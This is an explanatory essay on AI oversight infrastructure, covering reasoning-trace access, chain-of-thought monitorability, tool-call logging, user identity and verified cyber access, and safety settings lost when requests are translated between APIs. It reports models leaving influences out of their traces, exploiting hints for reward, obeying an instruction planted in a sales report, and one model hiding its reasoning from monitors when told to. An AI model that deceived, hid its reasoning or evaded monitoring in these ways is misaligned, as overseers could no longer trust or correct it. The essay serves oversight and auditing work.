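Suppose the sales app has emailed confidential figures to an outsider, and someone has to investigate. A log of the tool calls would show what the app did. The model's reasoning trace from before it acted may show why, but Open Responses lets the provider withhold it. An emerging common format for logs also leaves out the email's recipient and body by default.

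### What a reasoning trace can reveal

A reasoning model generates working text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before its answer. Developers train models to produce this text through reinforcement learning, and the models learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes. The trace works like scratch paper, because the model can use a figure it wrote earlier in a later step.

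A harmful plan with several steps may therefore have to be written out in the trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring requires the trace to contain the incriminating part of the reasoning, in a form that a monitor can read, whenever a harmful action requires reasoning. Monitoring fails if the model reasons in a private code, or if the action is so easy that the model needs no written reasoning. Copying an outsider's address from a report into an email probably needs none.

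Another model often monitors the traces, since nobody could read them all. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said its monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July if the monitor had been running.

### Raw, encrypted and summarised reasoning

Open Responses gives reasoning its own type of item, with three fields:

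- `content` holds the raw trace. The provider may shorten it or leave it out for reasons of safety, privacy or cost.
- `encrypted_content` holds reasoning that the deployer can't read. The deployer can send it back with the next request, so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.
- `summary` holds a short account of the main steps, meant to be safe to show to end users.

A summary can unintentionally omit important details. In the specification's example, a user asks where to eat dinner in downtown Seattle. The raw trace includes a preference for vegetarian choices and moderate prices, which the user never requested, but the summary mentions only distance and rating. This omission is harmless, but a summary of a longer plan could omit the one suspicious step.

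All three fields are optional, so a provider that leaves them empty still complies. The deployer then can't tell from the item whether the model barely reasoned or reasoned at length in text that the provider withheld. A count of reasoning tokens would distinguish these cases without disclosing the text. No one can confirm that a summary matches its trace without access to both.

### What each party can see

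Suppose the model obeys the false line planted in the sales report, and its raw trace includes "The report wants me to say sales rose everywhere, so I will." The provider returns only the false answer and a summary of the trace, "Reviewed the regional figures and wrote an overview".

| Part of the exchange | Deployer | Provider | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales report and answer | Yes | Yes | If either party shares them |
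| Raw trace | Only if the provider fills `content` | Yes | If the provider grants access |
| Encrypted trace | Can store it but not read it | Can decrypt it | Needs the provider's help |
| Summary | If the provider supplies one | Yes | If either party shares it |
| What the app did afterwards | Yes | Only what later requests reveal | If the deployer shares its logs |

The deployer knows the business and could spot the false figures by comparing the answer with the report, but nothing in the summary would prompt it to check. The provider has the incriminating sentence but may not be looking for it. An auditor with access to the raw trace could discover that the summary omitted that sentence. A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines is also the provider, so it can read everything.

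### Whether the trace mentions what changed the answer

A common test of reasoning traces is to plant a hint and check whether it appears in the trace. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. One kind placed the answer in metadata, and another relied on models' tendency to agree with people. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs, and an accurate account of the reasoning in those runs should have included the hint.

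The share of traces that did so ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its score better than its size did. Young took the design from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), which found 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. These percentages are approximate, because three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

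A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. This cruder measurement matters more for interface design because it shows that a deployer who sees only the answer misses much of what the raw trace contains.

How often models disclose an influence in their reasoning traces also depends heavily on what the influence is. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Harmful influences can still go unmentioned. Chen et al. found that models that had learned in training to exploit hints for a higher score mentioned this in their traces less than 2 per cent of the time.

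A model can use a hint about a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, so tests that use such hints may understate how useful traces are. A monitor also doesn't need a complete account of the model's reasoning, only enough to recognise misbehaviour. Guan and colleagues (2025) built tests around this weaker requirement. One model performs a task, and a monitor answers a question about what it did, such as whether it cheated on a coding problem. The score is the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches multiplied by the share of runs without misbehaviour that it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

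Guan and colleagues found that longer traces were generally easier to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied their tests to a Gemma model that generates text by diffusion, refining many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. The model wrote shorter traces than an ordinary Gemma model but was about as easy to monitor, so an unusual architecture does not always make traces less useful.

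### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its reasoning trace and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

OpenAI used the tests by Guan and colleagues, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter traces, including more that were empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote longer traces, but it remained in two sets of tasks, one on destructive actions and one on health questions. In the health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in the trace seemed independent of that opinion.

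Astra scored better than Sol when the monitor could see only actions and final outputs. Some of this was a real improvement, because Astra's answers more often acknowledged that a hint had influenced them. But in one test both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored higher because it hid them less well. A standard that relied on records of actions alone would therefore depend on a score that could fall if the model became better at hiding things.

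OpenAI also measured whether a model can control its reasoning trace when asked. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to avoid certain words. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to think about anything except a history question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer. That trace would be of no use to a monitor, even though it would be readable and complete.

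OpenAI's most worrying results mostly came from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and the ability to hide reasoning when told to is not evidence that a model does so unprompted. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal the reasoning for a hard task inside innocent text, and reported that Astra respected safety restrictions more often than Sol. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and outsiders can't repeat most of the work without the raw traces.

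Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, although its traces remained legible. They also cite an OpenAI incident report that printed plain-language "translations" beside the agents' original traces, presumably because the originals would have been hard to read.

A change in architecture could remove more of the reasoning from the trace. Press reports claimed that Astra uses a "looped" design, which processes text repeatedly inside the model before writing the next token. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared other companies would take the technique further. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

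A standard meant to ensure that traces contain the model's reasoning would have to govern how developers build and train models, because an API format can only reserve a field for the trace. The standard also couldn't easily set a minimum level of monitorability yet. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that nobody knows how much is enough for safety in a given setting.

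### Why providers hide traces, and who could still read them

Competitors can use raw traces to train their own models, which gives providers a business reason to hide them. Providers also have safety reasons, because a trace may contain dangerous information that the model withholds from its answer. It may also repeat personal details or the deployer's confidential instructions.

Publishing traces widely could even make them less useful for safety. If customers read every trace, the provider has an incentive to train away embarrassing passages. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising certain content in a trace during training can teach a model to hide its intentions while behaving as before. The provider has less incentive to do this if only monitors and auditors read the traces.

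Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers, and evaluators who work inside the developer. Developers in a pilot by the evaluator METR have already shared raw traces under agreed terms, and Google DeepMind says it may share them if a specific assurance goal justifies it. Outsiders would also need some details of the architecture to check whether the model does its hard reasoning in the trace. Anthropic has said it would generally try to share such details when they are highly relevant, but it considers the risk of leaks high.

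A shared format could give deployers and auditors different access to reasoning traces through permissions like the OAuth scopes in MCP. For the same kind of request, the server would return a summary to a deployer's token and the raw trace to an auditor's token. A tester could check this by sending one request with each token. Auditors could do much of their work with their own prompts, without reading customers' conversations.

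Access would also let auditors check what developers publish. Davies and Bearman propose five regular disclosures: access to traces and architecture, how readable the traces are, how faithful they are, how much misbehaviour the monitor catches, and how much the trace adds to a record of actions. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some but not all of these, and that together the three had published all five. Their figures are hard to compare because the companies use different methods.

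### What OpenTelemetry records

Logs cover the exchange itself and don't depend on the model explaining anything. OpenTelemetry is an open project that standardises the records software keeps of its own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. A call to a model is one span, and running a tool is another. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the names of the fields and how strongly it asks for each:

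| Level | Examples for a call to a model |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, provider's name |
| Required under certain conditions | Error type, conversation identifier, requested model |
| Recommended | Model that answered, response identifier, reason for stopping, token counts |
| Opt-in | Instructions, input and output messages, tool definitions |

Even a required field can be wrong. Many services accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the logging software may record "openai" when another company's model produced the response. The conventions describe this problem and suggest also checking the model's name and the server's address.

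OpenTelemetry recommends that logging software not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. A deployer can opt in and record them in the span, or store them elsewhere and put a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data, because the deployer can restrict who reads the messages while engineers still see the timings and errors.

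OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. The database company Greptime (2026) lists generative-AI changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. One renamed the provider field from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, and a later one added reasoning tokens. OpenTelemetry tells older logging software to keep its existing field names until the user opts in to the new ones. An investigator who searches the logs of two apps for the same field may therefore find it in only one.

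OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to their own repository, created in May (OpenTelemetry, 2026). Wang (2026), writing for the software company TrueFoundry, reports that on 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release in the new repository. A regulator could use the vocabulary now but would have to specify a version.

### A minimal record of one tool call

A useful incident record for the misdirected email needs seven fields. The values below are invented, and the last column shows how OpenTelemetry treats each field.

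| Field | Example | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | Part of every span |
| Model version | `example-large-2026-09` | Recommended, in the model's span |
| Request identifier | `resp_7f3a` | Recommended, in the model's span |
| Tool | `send_email` | Recommended |
| Arguments | Recipient, subject and body | Opt-in |
| Approval | Automatic, under the rule "drafts and replies" | No field |
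| Result | Accepted by the mail server | Opt-in |

With the default settings, an investigator would learn that the app called `send_email` at 09:14 but not where the email went, who allowed it or whether it arrived. The model's version and the request identifier are recorded in a different span from the tool call, so the deployer also has to keep the link between the two spans. A standard for incident records could make all seven fields compulsory for tools that send, delete or pay, and leave the content optional for a weather lookup.

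The approval field should show whether a person decided, an automatic rule decided, or there was no check. If a person decided, it should also record what they saw. Someone who approved "Send follow-up email?" without seeing the recipient did not approve sending it to an outsider. Identifying the approver is a separate problem.

The deployer could also store the encrypted trace with the record. After an incident, the provider could decrypt it for an auditor without showing it to the deployer. This would be especially useful where the customer has asked the provider to store nothing, because the deployer's copy might be the only one left. The provider would still need to be able to decrypt old traces, which Open Responses does not require.

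### Retention, privacy and tampering

Activity has to be logged before any complaint arrives, because nobody knows in advance which email will matter. But a complete log of a health app would contain users' private medical disclosures, and a thief could take them all at once. A sensible compromise is to keep the time, model, tool and identifiers for a long period and delete the content sooner, with a rule that stops deletion once someone reports an incident. Hiding names in the tool-call arguments helps less than it seems to, because investigators may need to know the recipient's address.

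The companies that keep the logs may have reasons to change them. For example, a deployer whose app sent an email without approval could later edit the log to show that approval was given. To make such edits detectable, the software can include in each record a hash of the previous one. If someone changes an old record, it will no longer match the hash stored in the next record. A deployer who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the software should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the company.

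This method reveals changes made to a record after it was written, but it doesn't prove that the record was accurate to begin with or that the software recorded every call. Matching request identifiers between the provider's and deployer's logs could reveal a model call that is missing from one of them. The log should also be stored where the model can't access it, since a model that can run commands might be able to delete it.

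### The AI Act's logging duties

Once the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act apply, Article 12 will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These systems include software for screening job applicants but not an ordinary app for sales emails. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

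The Act sets minimum log contents only for certain remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition. Their logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't specify a log format or particular fields, and it doesn't mention reasoning traces.

The logging duty also applies to the finished system, not to the general-purpose model inside it. A company that builds a recruitment tool on another firm's API must therefore produce logs, but it can record only what the API returns. If the API's response doesn't identify the exact model version, the company can't establish later which version produced a rejection.

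## Identifying the caller and the end user

An API key identifies the account to bill, but rarely the person or automated agent behind a request. A shared format can carry an identifier for the end user, but the deployer normally supplies it, so it works best against users who misuse an honest deployer's app. OpenAI and Anthropic now check identities themselves for access to their most dangerous cybersecurity capabilities.

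### Where the user's identity gets lost

Suppose Maria works for a wholesaler that uses the sales app, and she asks it to draft a follow-up email. Her request passes through several hands:

1. Maria logs in to the app, so the deployer knows her email address and her employer.
2. The app's server forwards her question to a router, using the deployer's API key. Unless the developer has added a field for the user, her request looks the same as a colleague's.
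3. The router calls the provider with a key of its own.
4. The provider can trace the question to the router's account. It may also receive a code for the deployer, but it has no sign of Maria.

An API key is only a string of characters, so the provider treats anyone who holds it as the deployer. If the app runs an agent overnight with the same key, the agent's requests also look like Maria's.

Checks on developers don't close this gap. OpenAI announced that organisations would have to verify themselves before using its newest models (Forrester, *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*). The analyst Avivah Litan pointed out that this verified the organisation but not its individual users (IT Brew, *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts*, 2025).

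### One identifier for each user

OpenAI's `safety_identifier` is meant to fill the gap. It replaced an older field called `user`, according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*. The app sends a hash of Maria's email address with every request she makes, so OpenAI can recognise that the requests come from the same person without learning her name. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests sending a session identifier instead.

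Suppose 5,000 people use an app built on an OpenAI model, and one of them keeps asking how to grow a dangerous pathogen. If the deployer doesn't send an identifier for each user, OpenAI first returns errors and sends the deployer a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model. With identifiers, OpenAI can block only that user, and the other 4,999 keep their access. OpenAI currently describes such blocks only for suspicious biological or chemical activity.

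The block works only if the deployer cooperates. The abuser could open a second account with a new email address, which would produce a new hash. OpenAI asks deployers to prevent this, and advises that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces the risk of misuse. Deployers also have to send the identifier separately to each of OpenAI's APIs, because it doesn't carry over.

False alarms are also a problem, because OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier. The deployer could restore an innocent user's access by issuing a new identifier, but doing the same for a guilty user would let them evade the block.

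Other providers have similar fields, and routers can translate between them. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a router that takes one code per user and sends it to OpenAI and Meta as `safety_identifier` and to Anthropic as `metadata.user_id`. The code stays with the request if the router switches providers. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* describes a router that instead uses the deployer's code to create a hashed identity and never forwards the original. If the deployer sends no code, all its users share one identity, and one person's violation can affect the whole account.

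A plain hash does not reliably hide a user's email address, because anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash each one and look for a match. The deployer can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the hash, or by giving each user a random number and keeping the record of who has which number private.

A standard could make the identifier compulsory, but a conformance test would show only that the field is filled in, not that the same person always gets the same code. A deployer who runs a malware app could invent a new code for every request. The provider might notice thousands of codes that each appear once, but it would then have to act against the deployer's account, as it would without identifiers.

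### Who vouches for a header

The 2026 version of the multi-provider Internet-Draft adds optional headers for a user's identity, groups and roles. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a request carries the name "alice" in `X-Authz-User-Id` and the group "platform-admins" in `X-Authz-User-Groups`. The router matches the group to an administrator's role and sends the question to a larger model with reasoning switched on. A free user who asks the same question gets a smaller model without reasoning. The draft uses roles to offer different levels of service, but a router could also use them to reserve a model that refuses less often for a verified security team.

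Anyone can type "platform-admins" into a header, so the draft assumes that an authentication gateway in front of the router checks alice's login and adds the identity headers. The router MUST accept identity headers only from such a gateway, and SHOULD remove any that the client has sent. An engineer can test this by logging in as a free user, forging the header and seeing which model answers.

This arrangement suits a company that runs both the gateway and the router. It is weaker when a request goes to another company. The gateway may take alice's name from a signed login token, but the header holds the name without the signature. A provider that received the header from a router would have to trust the router to report the name correctly. A signed statement would at least let the provider confirm who had issued it.

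### Verified access to cybersecurity capabilities

Identity matters most when the same request could come from a defender or a criminal. A security tester hired by a bank and a thief trying to rob it may ask for a working exploit in the same words. If the model responds to both in the same way, it either hinders the tester or helps the thief.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported that OpenAI launched a programme for verified defenders in February 2026 and later added tiers. OpenAI now calls the tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* replaced its single level of access with three levels in October 2026.

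| Tier | Intended work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking and fixing vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Businesses and enterprises |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Security operations, malware analysis, validating vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations |
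| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users |

The access a tier gives depends on the model. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Daybreak Red. Using GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires both Red and a further approval.

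Suppose a hospital's security team has Blue approval. An owner of the hospital's account first enables Daybreak for one internal project. The team then sends a request with that project's API key, names the model `gpt-6-sol`, and sets the field `access_programs.cyber` to `daybreak_blue`, as OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* instructs. The permission belongs to the approved organisation and project, and the field only lets approved users choose when to use it, so a stranger who copied the field into their own request should gain nothing.

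Anthropic asks individual applicants for a physical government ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations also supply details such as a business registration number. An in-house red team, which attacks its own company's systems to find weaknesses, must prove that the company has a security programme and that someone with authority approves each test in advance. Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for the highest tier.

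Both companies restrict members from passing their access on to customers. Under its programme's terms, OpenAI approves specific end-user IDs as well as the organisation's API keys, and members may not share either with third parties. Anthropic can approve a service in which a security firm's staff use Claude and give the customer only finished work, but it doesn't yet accept applications for products that let the customer prompt the model. These limits make sense because a verified firm that forwarded strangers' prompts would recreate the gap between the provider and Maria.

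Anthropic also has a way to verify a customer who reaches Claude through another company's platform. Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes a beta feature that lets a platform register its end customers and name one of them in a header on each request. The profile can include the customer's country and account status, which the platform supplies and Anthropic doesn't verify. A separate part lists trust grants, and an example in Anthropic's *Create User Profile* shows an active grant called `cyber`. To apply for the cyber programme, the customer follows a link from the platform and goes through verification directly with Anthropic.

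This is a better template for a shared format than a bare identity header, because it separates what the platform claims from what the provider has checked. But the platform still chooses which profile to name, so Anthropic has to trust it not to attach a verified customer's profile to someone else's question.

### Identifiers for agents

A user identifier helps the provider, but other people who deal with an AI agent may need identifying information too. If Maria's agent starts placing absurd orders with a supplier overnight, the supplier needs to know whom to call. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone who deals with that instance could use the identifier to look up information about it, such as its safety certifications or incident record. The paper considers identifiers most worthwhile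 where a system can have large effects, such as by making payments or contacting people.

The supplier would need a working contact at the deployer, but not Maria's name. The deployer could keep the link between the agent and Maria in its own records. A later paper by Chan and colleagues, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also discusses binding an agent to a person or company, so that someone is accountable for what it does.

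An agent that copies another agent's identifier could pass for it, so an agent must also prove that its identifier is its own. NIST, the US standards agency, addressed this problem in a February 2026 concept paper from its cybersecurity centre, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards, including the OAuth standards that MCP uses for tools, to their own agents. In it, NIST asked how an agent should prove its identity, how a user should delegate authority to it, and how logs could link its actions to a human. The paper set no requirements, and its examples concerned agents inside enterprises. An unknown agent from outside the organisation is harder to verify, because the recipient may have no reason to trust whoever issued its identity.

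### Privacy and exclusion

Scanning a user's passport is a much more serious intrusion than assigning them a random code, which is fairly mild. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reported that Anthropic had begun to ask some Claude users for government ID, checked by the company Persona, but had not specified the use cases. Anthropic's cyber programme also requires data retention, with exemptions for some organisations. Anthropic can therefore hold both a person's legal identity and a record of their questions. If every app required this, people with an embarrassing illness or an abusive partner might stop asking for help.

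The simplest protection is to require identification only for capabilities that need it. A hospital's penetration tester can reasonably be asked to show a passport, but someone who wants a recipe shouldn't have to.

Pseudonymous credentials could reduce the intrusion further. An issuer, such as a government office, would check Maria's passport once and place a credential on her phone. For each provider, the phone would compute a pseudonym f(s, p), where s is a secret in the credential, p is the provider's name, and f is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. The phone would also prove that s belongs to a valid credential without revealing s.

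Maria would always have the same pseudonym at OpenAI, so a block would still apply if she opened a new account. Her pseudonym at Anthropic would be different, and the two companies couldn't match them. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes credentials of this general kind to show that an online account belongs to a real person without revealing who. A similar credential could show that someone belongs to an approved security team. People could still lend or sell their credentials, and anyone issued two could evade a block.

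Credential requirements can exclude legitimate users. Forrester expected OpenAI's checks on organisations to require photo ID from a permitted country, which would shut out honest developers elsewhere. For Red Team Access, Anthropic expects a small testing firm without recognised accreditation to have been registered for at least a year and to have at least two certified testers. Even a talented researcher who works alone can apply only for Defense Access.

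Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, and rejected applicants can reapply after a week. Reapplying helps people who sent the wrong document, but not those rejected because of their country. A shared verification standard could at least let applicants choose among several kinds of evidence and give them a way to appeal.

### Stolen credentials and scattered requests

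Verification establishes who opened an account, but a thief may use it later. Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individual members of its cyber programme to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The passkey depends on a secret held in a physical device, so a stolen password isn't enough to log in.

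API keys are harder to protect because software uses them without anyone logging in. Anthropic's Defense Access allows only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it will allow none. The two higher tiers already require members to switch keys off. Anthropic recommends that software prove which approved environment it is running in to get a short-lived token. OpenAI requires requests to GPT-6 Cyber to come from approved network addresses. These measures make a stolen key far less useful, but an intruder who controls an approved machine can still send requests from it.

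An abuser can also avoid attention without stealing anything, by splitting the work between providers. They might ask one for a program that scans networks, another for help with a login flaw, and a third for a way to compress and upload files. Each request could pass as ordinary work, and no provider would see all three. A router that handled all three requests could detect the pattern, but the abuser could bypass it by opening a separate account with each provider.

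Providers could share lists of blocked users so that each can recognise people another has blocked. Vercel sends the same identifying code to different providers, which would make some matches possible, but matching would fail if each provider received a separate pseudonym. A shared list would also spread one company's mistaken blocks to all the others and show each company where else a person had been asking questions.

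A compromise would be to use both kinds of pseudonym. For ordinary requests, the phone would compute a different pseudonym for each provider. For restricted cyber capabilities, it would compute the pseudonym from a label shared by all participating providers instead of the provider's name, so that they could recognise the same person and compare warnings. This gives up some privacy, but only where the danger is greatest. This scheme still wouldn't catch someone who splits a project into requests too ordinary to need a credential, or who runs an open-weight model at home.

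## Technical obstacles: translation, self-hosted models and testing

At present, a safety setting in a shared format can be dropped without any error when a message is translated into a format that lacks it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove the software that enforces such settings. Checking that a message follows the format is quick, but testing a model's behaviour is slow, because supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 requests takes about 30,000 trials.

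### One request, three formats

Suppose the sales app runs on an OpenAI model, but OpenAI's server is overloaded and a router has to send the app's next request to Anthropic or Google instead. Three parts of the request matter for safety. The first is a developer message that the deployer added midway through the conversation: "The next document comes from our legal team, and you may follow its instructions." The second is a requirement to moderate the input and the answer. The third is an encrypted reasoning item from the previous turn, which the app is sending back.

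| Part of the request | OpenAI | Anthropic's compatibility layer | Google's Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer message midway | Stays in place | Text survives but moves to the start | Text survives but moves if the router puts it with the standing instructions |
| Moderation setting | Returns categories and scores | Disappears | Changes from scoring content to blocking it |
| Encrypted reasoning | Survives within the same organisation | Disappears | Disappears |

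Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer, offered for testing Anthropic's models, that accepts requests in OpenAI's older Chat Completions format, so the router would first have to convert the request. The layer joins all system and developer messages and moves them to the start of the conversation. If the deployer's message refers to "the next document", that phrase might then seem to mean the first document in the conversation, which a stranger may have written. The message could then give authority to the wrong text, even though its wording is unchanged.

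Anthropic's own format can keep such a message in place. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains how a deployer can add a system message at the point where it starts to apply. The company introduced this feature on 28 May 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8. A router could use it, but only for models that support it.

The moderation setting is harder to translate because it works differently for each provider. OpenAI's setting specifies a moderation model and a policy, and the results don't block the answer. Google's nearest equivalent pairs a category, such as harassment, with a threshold above which the API blocks the content. To translate OpenAI's setting into Google's, the router would have to supply a threshold itself. If it omitted the setting, Gemini 2.5 and later models would run with their adjustable filters off by default, although the built-in protections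 against harms such as child abuse would still apply.

Translation in the opposite direction is more dangerous. An app written for Google may rely on the API to withhold harassing text. After a switch to OpenAI, the API would return such text with a score, and the app would display it unless its developer had written code to check the score.

Encrypted reasoning is useful only to a provider that can decrypt it. It may not transfer between two customers of the same provider. A sample reply in OpenAI's documentation lists a reasoning item as "removed" because of an `organization_mismatch`. Anthropic checks Claude's earlier reasoning against the system prompt, the tools and every message before it. If any of these has changed, the API may reject the request or drop the reasoning. A router that moved a developer message to the start of a conversation could therefore invalidate Claude's reasoning.

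Both companies have a field called `input_transformations` that can report such removals, although Anthropic's version is still in beta. A shared format could extend this to routers, which would list everything they moved, changed or dropped. The deployer's software could then reject an answer if the list included a safety setting.

Some losses in Anthropic's compatibility layer affect safeguards from earlier sections:

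- The layer ignores `strict`, the setting that forces tool calls to fit a schema. If the deployer has limited `send_email` to three approved addresses, the model could still propose a fourth, and the deployer's own code would have to catch it.
- It ignores the `user` and `metadata` fields, so a code for the end user in either field never takes effect.
- The refusal field in its replies is always empty. A dashboard that counted refusals by that field would show none.
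- On some models, the text may lack a watermark if the deployer has changed `temperature`, a setting for how random the output is. The deployer might need that watermark to comply with EU law.

The deployer's instructions can also disappear without any change of provider. A request to OpenAI can include them in a field called `instructions`, but they don't carry over when the next request continues from a stored response. OpenAI designed this so that developers could easily swap instructions. If a router's programmer assumed that the instructions persisted, the router would lose the deployer's rules after one turn.

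### Why a common format leaves things out

Scotti and colleagues compare the present situation to the early years of cloud computing, when researchers had to develop ways of working with each vendor's interface. They write that a common interface can come from either finding a standard that fits the most widely adopted product or getting people to adopt a new one. Open Responses took the first route by building on OpenAI's format.

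Scotti and colleagues also warn that a wrapper around existing APIs can't supply functions those APIs lack. They want deployers to constrain any model's output with a grammar, from outside the provider's server. This requires the probabilities that the model assigns to possible tokens, and not every API returns them. Anthropic's compatibility layer always leaves the field for them empty. A deployer who used such a grammar to keep replies within approved wording would have to rebuild the safeguard with Anthropic's own structured outputs.

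A common format that requires only what every provider already supports would therefore omit most of the safety fields. Including them as optional fields instead would let providers leave them out and still comply.

### Fields that software may ignore

Suppose a provider called Acme adds an optional field, `acme:output_filter`, that lets a deployer ask for harassing answers to be blocked. If another provider's server doesn't recognise the field, it might process the request without it, and nothing in the reply would show that no filter had run.

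Such tolerance is useful for most features. If a server ignores a request for faster service, the user waits a little longer. Bifrost, a router, silently drops seven settings when it translates a request for Claude, including the service tier and the seed for random choices, according to its documentation. None of these is a safety setting, but the same method would also drop a safety setting without notice.

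Open Responses applies a similar tolerance to replies, so an app may drop a provider's safety warning just as quietly.

Providers can choose to return an error instead. In October 2025, Anthropic's compatibility layer removed audio from a request and answered the rest. If someone had sent a voicemail and asked whether the caller sounded threatening, the model would have received only the question. The layer now rejects requests that contain audio, which is much safer for apps that need the recording, though less convenient for apps that could work without it.

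### Critical extensions

X.509, the standard format for the digital certificates that identify websites, has a general solution to this problem. A certificate can contain extensions, and its issuer marks each one as critical or non-critical. Software that doesn't recognise an extension may ignore it if it is non-critical, but must reject the whole certificate if it is critical.

One such extension limits the names for which an organisation may issue certificates, for example to addresses ending in `example.com`. A browser that ignored this limit could accept a certificate from that organisation for a bank's website, so it is better for the browser to reject a certificate it can't fully interpret.

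A model API could work the same way. In the following sketch, which no provider uses, the deployer marks the filter as critical:

```json
{
  "model": "example-large",
  "input": "Draft the follow-up email.",
  "acme:output_filter": {"harassment": "block_medium"},
  "critical": ["acme:output_filter"]
}
```

A server without the filter would have to return an error before running the model. Anyone could test this by marking a made-up extension as critical and checking that the request fails.

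Older servers would ignore the `critical` field as well. X.509 avoided this problem because version 3 of the certificate format introduced extensions and their critical markings together, and each certificate includes its version number. Open Responses requires only two request headers, for authorisation and content type, and neither contains a version number. One remedy would be to send requests with critical extensions to a new web address. Older servers would have nothing at that address and would return an error.

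Critical extensions in replies would be less dependable. An app that rejects a reply loses an answer its user wants, unlike a browser, which protects its user by rejecting a bad certificate. A careless developer could delete the check without the provider knowing. These extensions would also conflict with the current text of Open Responses, which requires apps to be able to ignore unknown streaming events safely.

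Strictness also reduces compatibility. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can add a field that sets how long a server should store part of a prompt. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, another router, some strict servers reject the entire request because of this field, so LiteLLM removes it by default. Removing a storage setting is sensible, but a router that removed a critical filter in the same way would cancel the protection.

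A standard would therefore need a rule that routers must pass on a critical extension or return an error. This rule would leave apps with fewer providers to switch to. If five providers accept an app's requests and only two support the filter, the app has one backup instead of four. A children's app should probably accept having fewer backups, but a weather app has little reason to.

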